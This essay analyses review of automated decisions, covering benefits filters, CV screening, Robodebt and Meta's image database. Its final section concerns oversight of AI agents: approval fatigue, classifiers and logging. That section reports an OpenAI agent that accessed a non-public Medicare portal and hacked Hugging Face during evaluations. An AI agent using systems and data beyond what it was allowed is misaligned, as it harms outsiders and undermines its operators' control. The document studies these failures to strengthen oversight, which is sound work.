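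Several features make the mistake easier to find. People who start filling in a form online see a notice that software may decide the matter. If the authority invites a jobseeker to comment before it decides and she submits her own statement, an official has to deal with it. For at least five years after a case closes, the KEHA Centre must be able to show which rules the software applied and at which stages an official took part.

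An employer could keep the same kind of record for the applicant with the missing degree. It would show a reviewer that the parser found no qualification, that this lowered her score, and that no recruiter opened her CV. Without the record, the reviewer has only the low score. The applicant would still be worse off than the Finnish jobseeker in one respect, because she will not receive a later decision that she could appeal.

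### Why institutions automate the early stages

Institutions have good reasons to put software at the start of the process. At six minutes each, reading all 10,000 applications to the invented graduate scheme would take 1,000 hours. The ICO notes that candidates increasingly use generative AI to produce applications, so employers receive more of them, and the applications may reveal less about the person. ICO guidance for jobseekers cites an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

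Candidates may also get a faster answer, and software may treat the same qualification the same way in every application. In research for the ICO, members of the public accepted that automation could make choices fairer and more consistent, and were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs. They were more wary of tools that profile people, such as online behavioural assessments, and worried that automation could introduce new biases.

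Comparing the software with a recruiter who reads every CV attentively would also be unfair, because a company with too few recruiters might read only the first 500 applications to arrive. The applicants it ignored would be no better informed than those the software rejected, and order of arrival is a worse criterion than most scores.

Consistency is a disadvantage when the software is wrong. A tired recruiter may overlook one applicant's degree, but a parser that can't read two-column CVs will miss the degree on every one of them. If many employers buy the same parser, it may miss an applicant's degree wherever she applies.

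Clyde argues that human review can't keep up with automation, because if there were enough people to review every decision properly, they could have made the decisions themselves. This is a good argument against promising that a person will check everything. But an institution can still examine some of the discarded cases, and the people affected can help it choose which ones if they know what happened.

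### Telling people at each stage

The most basic remedy is to tell people when an automated stage ends or limits their chances. The ICO found that candidates usually knew employers were using automated tools, because the tools were an obvious part of the process. But most of the privacy information it reviewed was too vague to explain how employers processed candidates' data or whether software made decisions. A sentence such as "we use technology in recruitment" doesn't tell an applicant that the system found no degree.

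Suppose the invented benefits office sends a notice to all 5,000 people whose applications the filter discards, and they ask for review at the same rates as people who receive refusals. That produces 200 requests from the 1,000 eligible people and 200 from the other 4,000. Reviewers who recognise 70% of the mistakes will correct 140 of them in 1,200 hours, or about 8.6 hours per correction. The office then corrects 560 of its 4,000 mistakes, which brings the share back to 14%. Eligible people whose applications the filter discarded then have the same rather poor chance of a correction as eligible people who were refused.

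A specific notice might do better. An applicant can more easily answer "We have treated your application as a copy of one made by someone at your address" than "We could not process your application." Notices after every technical step would be excessive, and few people would read them all. Employers also have some reason to withhold details. As Inside Privacy reports, the ICO accepts that too much information could help candidates game the system. That may justify keeping the weight of each factor secret, but it hardly justifies hiding the fact that the software found no degree.

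### Sampling the discarded cases

Some people will never respond to a notice, so the institution also has to look for mistakes itself. If the invented office drew 250 of the 5,000 discarded applications at random, about 50 would come from eligible people. Auditors who recognised all of them would estimate that 20% of the discards were mistakes, give or take about five percentage points. At three hours a case, the audit would take 750 hours. It would directly correct only about 50 cases, but it would show that the filter had made roughly 1,000 mistakes that no review of refusals could detect.

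An employer's audit sample needs to include some of the lowest-scoring applications as well as those just below the threshold, where a small error in the score changes the result. A sample taken only from just below the threshold would probably miss the applicant with no recorded degree, whose score may be close to zero. The auditors also need the original CVs.

Sampling is harder in recruitment than in benefits because an auditor can establish whether a claimant was eligible, but an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Similarly, a lender never learns whether someone it turned down would have repaid the loan. The employer could mix rejected applications with shortlisted ones, hide the scores and ask recruiters which applicants they would interview. It could also interview a few rejected applicants chosen at random. Both methods compare the software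 with human judgement, which may also be biased, but they would at least expose missing degrees.

None of this is possible if the institution deletes discarded applications at once. Data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than needed, so the institution has to decide in advance how long to keep discarded cases for checking. It could delete most of them after a few months and keep only the sample for longer.

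### Reopening an early step

A reviewer who finds the mistake must also be able to correct it at the stage where it happened. In the benefits office, she can do this fairly simply by restoring the application and having the main software or a caseworker decide it. But if she has authority only over refusals, she may have to tell the claimant to apply again, and the claimant could lose the benefit for the months in between.

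Correcting a ranking is more difficult, because a change for one applicant affects the others. If counting the missing degree would have put the applicant at number 300, a recruiter should read her application, as with the 500 who made the cut. If the recruiter would have shortlisted her, the employer must either interview 101 people or drop someone already invited. The extra interview is clearly fairer. Once all 50 places are filled, the employer can offer her little more than an apology or a place in the next round, so reviews need to happen before the interviews finish.

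When another organisation runs the early stage, the reviewer may have no power over it. A bank employee who suspects that a credit score is wrong can set it aside for one loan, but she can't correct it at the agency, and the next bank will receive the same score. The SCHUFA judgment also gives the borrower rights against the agency. The borrower can use them only if she knows that the score caused the refusal, so the bank's letter should say so, name the agency and explain how to challenge the score there.

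## Whether review of single cases corrects the system

A reviewer who reverses a refusal changes one outcome, but the software keeps applying the rule that produced the refusal. Premise 6 of the argument for later review is that the institution uses what reviewers learn to correct the system.

Suppose the invented benefits office's software refused the claimant over her disabled brother's money because it counts every account in a claimant's name as her own savings, and 300 of the office's 3,000 wrong refusals a year go to carers like her. At the usual rates, 60 of them ask for a review and 42 win. Paying the 42 corrects their outcomes, and changing the rule stops the office from refusing another 300 carers next year. Neither helps the other 258 carers it refused this year, of whom 240 never asked for a review and 18 asked and lost. Someone has to search the old files to find them.

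### How Robodebt produced debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government launched in 2015 to claim back welfare payments. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. According to the inquiry's overview, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces, the Department of Human Services (DHS) compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income benefit recipients had declared. DHS identified 866,857 possible overpayments for the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. Where the figures differed, it required recipients to go online.

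The tax office's figures covered a year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. If a recipient did not supply her fortnightly earnings, the scheme could spread the annual total evenly across the year, much as MiDAS did with quarterly earnings in Michigan. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in ten fortnights of work, then claim a benefit for the other 16 and truthfully report no income. Averaging gives her $500 in every fortnight of the year. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar above $100, the scheme would calculate that she had been overpaid $200 in each of the 16 fortnights, a debt of $3,200. Every figure in the government's records would be correct, so a reviewer who checked only those records would find nothing wrong.

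Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students because Australia's tax and academic years do not coincide.

The law required the government to prove a debt, but the Robodebt letters pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Some would have needed payslips several years old to do so. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, identify this reversal of the burden of proof as the scheme's key legal fault. The royal commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism", as Amy Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

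### What the tribunal decided

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that carried out fresh reviews. Terry Carney, who had worked there for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled against the debts. According to the Goulburn Post, he found that recipients did not have to supply payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging was not strong enough evidence of one. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, dates Carney's first such ruling to 8 March 2017. Shorten told Parliament that the commission had found 424 tribunal cases against averaging.

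Each ruling settled one person's debt. If DHS thought the tribunal was wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the decisions would have become public, but it did not. The commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, said the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued averaging. Because the rulings stayed private, someone who received a debt letter in 2018 could not easily learn that the tribunal had cancelled debts like hers.

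The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the commission's finding that neither DHS nor the department responsible for welfare policy had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior staff. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, admitted to the commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). But a colleague of Bundy's warned, in an email shown at the hearings, that leaving a "zero-debt" decision unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box".

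Carney told ABC News (2023) that if the department had acted on his decisions, the scheme might have affected only a few hundred people instead of nearly half a million. That estimate seems optimistic, since DHS was already sending letters on a large scale before his first ruling. But an early appeal could have spared most of the people affected later.

The government stopped raising debts based only on averaging in November 2019, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). In May 2020 it announced it would refund repayments on any debt based wholly or partly on averaging. An Ombudsman's report quoted by barnoldlaw (2021) adds that the agency then reduced the outstanding debts to zero. By then recipients had brought a class action. The judge who handled the settlement wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by following the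 tribunal or asking a court to settle the question.

In Bovens's terms, the department was accountable for each debt that someone disputed, because it explained itself to a forum, the tribunal, which judged it and changed the result. But the tribunal could decide only the case in front of it, so the department could lose repeatedly and keep running the scheme.

The problem may not have ended with Robodebt. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on another method of calculating welfare debts. Two months later, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review the affected debts under its own interpretation of the law instead of the tribunal's. A department may have good reasons to disagree, but people with the same kind of debt need a court to decide which interpretation is right.

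### One wrong entry in a matching database

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that turned the national police crest into a picture of officers beating someone on the ground. Facebook's owner, Meta, keeps databases of images that its reviewers have marked as breaking the rules, and software removes posts that match them. Someone had wrongly added the cartoon to one of these databases, and the software removed the user's post in January 2022.

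Meta removed many posts of the same cartoon because it had entered the image in a database, according to the 2022 decision *Colombia police cartoon* by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% succeeded, but Meta left the cartoon in the database until the case reached the Board.

The successful appeals restored posts but did not correct the database entry. Each appeal concerned only whether one post should come back, and a successful appeal did not automatically lead anyone to re-examine the database. The software could therefore remove the next copy an hour later.

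Every appeal concerned the same image, so the usual objection to overturn rates, that people who appeal are not typical, matters much less here. Each successful appeal was evidence about the same database entry, and the first five or ten would have justified checking it. Unlike DHS, Meta accepted its reviewers' reasoning in nearly every case, but it had not connected their work to the database.

### Procedures designed for human error

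Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions about Australia's proposed AI ethics framework to learn how people expected challenges to automated decisions to work. The submissions came from companies, universities, public bodies, community groups and individuals. Most proposed procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman, regulator or court. Few asked whether those procedures would suit software. Deakin University was an exception, suggesting that people might need new institutions for challenging an algorithm's design, individually or together.

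The researchers point out that existing procedures were developed to deal with human mistakes and biases. If one official misunderstands the rule about relatives' money, reversing her decisions may correct most of the damage, but reviewing one carer's case at a time leaves most of it in place when the software has the rule wrong.

The submissions came mainly from academics and the private sector, so they do not show what the public wants. Borrowing an old procedure is not necessarily a mistake. Australian administrative law already offered appeals that could settle a legal question for everyone, and Robodebt continued partly because the department did not use them. Lyons and colleagues allow that existing processes may be the best available. More worryingly, they cite the AI Now Institute's point that governments have used the existence of appeals as a reason to resist reform.

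### Records that let a reviewer trace a fault

A reviewer who suspects that 42 similar mistakes have one cause needs more than the claim files. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes keeping records at four stages of a system's life. Cobbe, Lee and Singh developed the framework for machine learning but say it can apply to algorithmic systems in general. The table applies it to the carers.

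| Stage | Examples of records | What they could show in the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, legal basis, impact assessment, supplier's contract | Whether anyone considered accounts held for relatives |
| Model building | Choice of data, preparation, training and testing | That no test claim included such an account |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, software version, what staff did, later effects | Which account caused the refusal, and which other claims the same version decided |
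| Investigation | Audits, their findings, changes made, disclosures | That reviewers had already reversed similar refusals |

The approach comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether officials followed a proper process and seldom whether they reached the right result. A court can examine which facts an authority considered without understanding every calculation inside a model. Cobbe and colleagues therefore think research on explaining models has neglected much of what a reviewer needs. An explanation that the carer's savings exceeded the limit would be accurate but would not show that the designers had forgotten about carers.

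They want institutions to record what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the manual. They also advise against recording everything, because excessive records endanger privacy and can make the useful ones hard to find. An institution has to decide in advance who will need to examine the system and why.

Good records would have helped less with Robodebt, because the government already had a warning. According to Shorten, the initial legal advice was that the scheme did not comply with the legislation. To make such advice harder to ignore, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that any legal advice on whether a new policy needs a change in the law accompany the proposal when it circulates to other agencies or to ministers. The commission also wants government bodies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent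 experts.

Courts may not see these records even if they exist. Legal scholar Paul Daly explains in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (Administrative Law Matters) that judicial review relies on the information that was before the decision-maker at the time, so evidence about how an agency designed its software, or how the software affected staff over several years, will often be missing. He adds that remedies may be limited to a declaration. Safeguards based on impact can fail too. A Canadian government directive imposes stricter requirements on systems with greater effects, but Daly suggests that Robodebt might not have qualified as high-impact under it because its consequences were reversible.

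### Three ways to include a person

The person's role in the process also affects what anyone can learn from it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these roles using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, not counting the option of halting the program.

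- Trivial monitoring: the program asks no real questions. The person can stop it but cannot otherwise change the result, like a driver who may only accept or reject one suggested route. Mathematically, the program computes a total function that does not depend on her.
- Endpoint action: the program asks one real question and immediately gives her answer as its output. The driver picks one of several routes. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
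- Involved interaction: the program asks more than one real question, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The driver and the software work out the journey together. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Chiodo and colleagues also include human interventions that the program did not invite. On that basis, a fresh review is roughly an endpoint action for claimants who request one, but no person takes part in anyone else's case.

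They favour involved interaction because each question shows a little of what the program is doing, which splits one large black box into several smaller ones. But they argue this makes responsibility harder to assign, since many human and machine steps combine to produce the result. They call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

Suppose a caseworker at the invented office receives the refused carer's file with a recommendation and chooses to refuse the claim, which is an endpoint action. Her part in the refusal is obvious, but the reason for the recommendation is not. Now suppose the software instead asks her whether the money in the account belongs to the claimant, and she wrongly answers yes. It then asks whether any of the savings are exempt, she answers no, and it refuses the claim. The refusal is now much easier to explain from the log. Responsibility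 is also clearer, because the office can rerun the claim with the first answer changed. If the software then grants it, the caseworker's wrong answer decided the outcome.

The office can therefore avoid the trade-off in at least one simple case, where the rules are fixed and it keeps the answers, but the trade-off returns in harder cases. If two caseworkers each gave a wrong answer that was enough on its own for a refusal, correcting either answer alone would change nothing, and both caseworkers could appear blameless. If the software adapts to its users, the office may be unable to repeat the process. If the screen defined "belongs to" as "is in the name of", the office could use the log to trace the refusal to the caseworker's answer, but not to the designer who caused that answer.

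### When the reviewer has little power

The simpler arrangements make it easy to find the person who confirmed a decision, but that person may not be the one who should answer for it. Chiodo and colleagues discuss the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car, in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but could not classify someone crossing the road outside a designated crossing. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Chiodo and colleagues report that the driver, not the company, bore criminal and civil liability.

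If the allegation was true, the driver was partly to blame. But the driver did not design the system, which left a fifth of a second to respond. Sterz and colleagues, whom the paper cites, list four conditions for effective oversight: understanding the system, enough self-control to act on one's judgement, power to intervene, and intentions that fit the task. These conditions are also a reasonable test of how much blame an overseer deserves.

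Suppose a reviewer in the invented office can see only the balance of the carer's account and has no authority to request documents. If she upholds the refusal, the office should be held responsible, because managers chose what she could see and do. The reviewer would share the responsibility if the carer had sent a bank letter showing that the money belonged to the carer's brother and she ignored it. She would also share it if she noticed the pattern and told nobody, provided the office had given her somebody to tell.

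The supplier may also be at fault. When nobody can tell how much each party contributed to the harm, Chiodo and colleagues look to British asbestos litigation, in which the courts divided liability between employers according to how much exposure each had caused. That suits defendants better than victims, who have to pursue each employer. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma, the cancer in those cases, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one responsible employer. A refused claimant would also be better off if she could recover everything from the office and leave the office to pursue its supplier.

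Senior officials can be even harder to hold to account than a reviewer. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report on them, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), appeared nine years after Carney's first ruling. The royal commission also recommended letting the authorities investigate agency heads and make disciplinary declarations against them after they have left the public service.

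### Overturn rates that trigger an investigation

An office could investigate whenever reviewers reverse many decisions of the same kind. The Oversight Board recommended something similar after the cartoon case, asking Meta to reassess database entries that lead to many appeals, many of them successful.

The invented office could not use its overall overturn rate for this purpose, because the rate is 29% with the carers included and 27% without them, a difference too small to notice. Among the carers alone, reviewers reverse 42 of 60 refusals, or 70%. The office would therefore have to record the reason for each reversal and count reversals by reason.

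Suppose the tenth reversal for the same reason triggers an investigation. If the fault begins on the first day of the year and reviews take three months, the tenth reversal comes after about six months, by which time the office has refused about 150 carers. If reviews take one month, it comes after about four months and 100 refusals.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to report overturn rates to senior executives every quarter, along with trends in tribunal decisions and settlement and withdrawal rates. Settlements matter because an agency that settles with everyone who seems likely to win will lose few cases at the tribunal. In the 11 months to May 2024, people lodged 9,068 tribunal cases about decisions by Services Australia, the successor to DHS, which should be enough to reveal common faults. The Ombudsman found that only two of the four agencies it examined had an agency-wide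 approach to learning from such cases.

A trigger can also discourage honest review. If a tenth reversal brings an investigation, a manager may want to avoid a tenth, even if the decision under review was wrong. Random audits would provide a check, as would having someone outside the office count the reversals.

### Duties to reopen similar cases

Once the office has found the fault, it should look for everyone else affected. The Australian refunds show that a government can do this without waiting for individual complaints. Eligibility depended on how the agency had calculated a debt, so people could get a refund even if they had never disputed it.

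Suppose that 4,000 of the invented office's refusals each year are based on savings, and that a search for accounts with a relative's name attached narrows these to 1,000. Reading them takes 500 hours at half an hour each. If the readers find all 258 remaining carers, each correction takes about 1.9 hours, compared with 10.4 for review on request. If the file does not record whose money it is, the office must write to all 4,000 people and depend on their replies.

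A duty to reopen cases should explicitly include the 18 carers who lost their reviews. Otherwise, an office might treat their cases as closed, leaving them worse off for having complained.

### Power to suspend the system

Investigations and searches take time, and the software may keep making the same mistake until they finish. The royal commission recommended that the agency stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, where the law allows, but this protects only the people who object. Suspending the rule would protect everyone, and can be done without switching off the whole system. The invented office could still automate approvals and send only refusals based on savings to caseworkers, which would take about 167 hours a month.

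Officials who have promised savings are badly placed to make that decision. The commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how far public servants would go to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". It also criticises the tribunal, the Ombudsman and two other bodies as ineffective at hindering the scheme, so independence was not enough without the power or readiness to intervene.

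Australia has since replaced the tribunal. In the 2024 speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Justice Kyrou discussed provisions intended to help the new body prevent similar failures. The Ombudsman has urged agencies to train staff in the new powers to refer and escalate cases. The royal commission also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

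Monitoring and auditing do not by themselves include the power to stop an automated rule. A regulator or tribunal could have a limited version of that power, such as the power to suspend one rule for 30 days and renew the suspension unless the agency shows that the rule is lawful or appeals to a court. A mistaken suspension would delay some correct refusals and take up agency staff time. In the Robodebt case, a suspension would have forced the department to defend income averaging in public or stop using it.

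## AI agents whose actions are checked afterwards

An agency can suspend a faulty rule once it knows which rule caused the mistakes. This is harder with an AI agent, which carries out a long task by taking many actions on its own, each based partly on the results of earlier ones. Given a single instruction, an agent might spend an hour searching websites, editing files and sending messages.

Suppose the hypothetical benefits office gives an agent 1,000 claims with missing income records and tells it to complete them. Each claim takes about 40 actions. For one claimant, the agent finds two companies with her employer's name and writes to the wrong one. The company truthfully replies that it has never employed her. The agent records that she made the job up and closes her claim.

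She can contest the closure, but a reviewer who opens the file will find a genuine letter supporting it. The mistake happened many actions earlier, and every later action relied on it. From the email, a company she has never worked for also learned that she is claiming benefits. Reopening the claim doesn't undo that disclosure, and the company has no decision to contest and little reason to suspect a mistake.

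Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent takes 40 actions to process each claim, and one action in 200 goes wrong independently of the others, about 18% of claims will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.995⁴⁰).

### Approving, watching and reading the record

The office could have an employee approve every action in advance. At 15 seconds each, approving the 40,000 actions would take 167 hours, and the agent would have to wait each time. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes the same problem with the default settings of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A user who must approve each step can't "kick off a large task and walk away".

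The employee could instead watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong. The agent then works without pauses, but she has to notice the wrong address before the email goes out, and she probably won't if she is watching five agents at once.

She could instead read the record after the agent has finished. This is later review. Unlike the other two methods, it lets her see how the whole task turned out and trace a bad result back to its cause, provided the office kept a record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a conceptual paper, assesses activity logs of this kind, real-time monitoring and agent identifiers as ways of finding out who uses an agent, where, how and why. With an identifier, the company that received the stray email could find out whose agent sent it and complain.

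### How people supervise a coding agent

Most of the evidence on what users do comes from programming, and much of it from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Among other things, it measured the share of Claude Code sessions in which the user let every action proceed without manual approval, counting only interactive use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025.

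New Claude Code users used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them used it in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but an interruption may only mean that the user had thought of something to add. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also just reflect people changing a setting, since Claude Code asked for approval by default, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier.

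Newer figures suggest that people who approve each action don't check very carefully. Users accept 97% of requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests probably concern harmless commands, so the high rate proves little by itself. By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though they may do so because they want something different, not because the plan is dangerous.

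Anthropic also commissioned an experiment, which is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. If the employee in the invented office also caught only 5%, her 167 hours would stop about 10 of the agent's 200 mistakes.

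Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier (software that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having a person approve every action as well would have raised the total to 943. Both missed the other 110.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers protecting their own code may do better. Anthropic also sells the product and was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. Its figures from real use are weaker evidence, because users often choose the mode themselves and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with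 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Without auto mode, users might not carefully approve each action either. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. In auto mode, software checks actions before they run, although the user may see them only afterwards, if at all. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When output grows faster than the number of reviewers

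Faster agents produce more work for people to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. Because this review happens before the merge, the study is relevant to how much reviewers can handle, but not to when they should review.

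The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then it had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
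| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that reached a decision without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled. If both comparisons start from the same months, the number of changes without human review grew about ninefold, far more than the share did.

Reviewers had too much to review, but they do not seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar finding from the code repositories of 224 organisations. The share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author was typically lower for AI pull requests,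 with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

The company's developers did not have to undo more of their changes as human review declined. That could mean the missing reviews had not been catching many mistakes, or that the mistakes haven't surfaced yet. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting undone changes misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its developers could spend on it.

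Reviewers who have no time to read changes before they take effect will not have more time afterwards, because new changes keep arriving. Later review saves work only if they read less, either by sampling the changes or by concentrating on results that look wrong.

### The Medicare portal

An incident involving an OpenAI agent in June 2026 tested later review outside programming. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), the agent gained access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

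The agent's actions didn't need approval, and nobody at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed them. The dates below come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Delay (Australian dates, 2026) | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Access to the portal, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record, no later than 12 August | At most 54 days |
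| Notification | OpenAI's internal record | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Reading the email | 10 September | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Reaching the Prime Minister's office | 10 September | 19 September | Nine days |

The review itself caused the delay in discovery. OpenAI was looking back through its training incidents because its agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Without that hack, OpenAI might have found the Medicare breach later or not at all. The search covered billions of runs, most of which presumably contained nothing of interest.

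OpenAI chose to delay notification. For at least four weeks, it knew about a weakness in a government system that the government did not know about and so could not repair. Better monitoring would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI then sent its email to an address for tips from the public, and Services Australia was responsible for the day and a half before anyone read it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had learned it was better to inform them "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

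That admission is a problem for any review that relies on affected people to start it. The wrongly refused claimants in the invented office at least receive a letter, but Services Australia received nothing for almost three months, and only the agent's operator had the record.

In Bovens's terms, the hearing was a fairly good example of accountability. OpenAI explained itself to the committee, whose chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable". The company mostly suffered bad publicity, which Bovens counts as a consequence. But the committee could question OpenAI only because the company had chosen to report itself.

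Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but one quick notification doesn't show that the alarm catches most incidents.

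OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in October that they could choose whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that America's existing transparency laws wouldn't cover some other OpenAI incidents.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, including compulsory reporting within a set time and a new regulator that can impose penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from those penalties. This seems sensible, because a company that alone holds the evidence will be tempted not to look for it if every discovery leads to a fine. The protection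 would need limits, or a company could rely on reporting breaches promptly instead of preventing them.

### Which actions should wait for a person

The case for checking agents' actions afterwards is strongest for trivial actions, which are most of what agents do. Requiring approval slows the work, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that people stop reading the requests. Nobody could have approved each action in billions of OpenAI runs, and people can't read all the records afterwards either. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with help from its own models, so people may see only what the models pick out.

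The case for prior approval applies to far fewer actions, those that cannot be reversed and those that affect outsiders. An operator whose agent deletes her own files has at least accepted the risk of using it, but a stranger whose data the agent exposes has not, and may never learn whom to complain to. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If that is roughly right, requiring approval for them would add little work.

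Outsiders are harder to protect with such a rule because ordinary work affects them all the time. Looking up figures on a public website is harmless, and a researcher would soon tire of approving it. The Medicare agent's task began as that kind of work. An operator therefore has to define the boundary by what the agent may access, for instance by letting it read public pages and requiring a person's approval for anything else. The operator also needs a way to enforce the boundary that doesn't rely on the agent to recognise it.

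In the invented office, two kinds of action would have to wait for a caseworker. If the agent proposes to close 300 claims and she spends ten minutes on each before the closure takes effect, that takes 50 hours. If the agent also finds more than one possible employer for 50 claimants and she spends three minutes choosing the right one for each, that adds 2.5 hours. The total, about 53 hours, is less than a third of the time needed to approve everything, and she can give each case far more than 15 seconds. Staff could check a sample of the remaining actions afterwards.

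Asking for approval less often will not be enough, because Anthropic's testers accepted about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The caseworker also needs a question that she can answer from the evidence in front of her. She can easily approve "Send email?" without thinking, but she has to look at the payslip to answer "Two companies have this name. Which one employed the claimant?"
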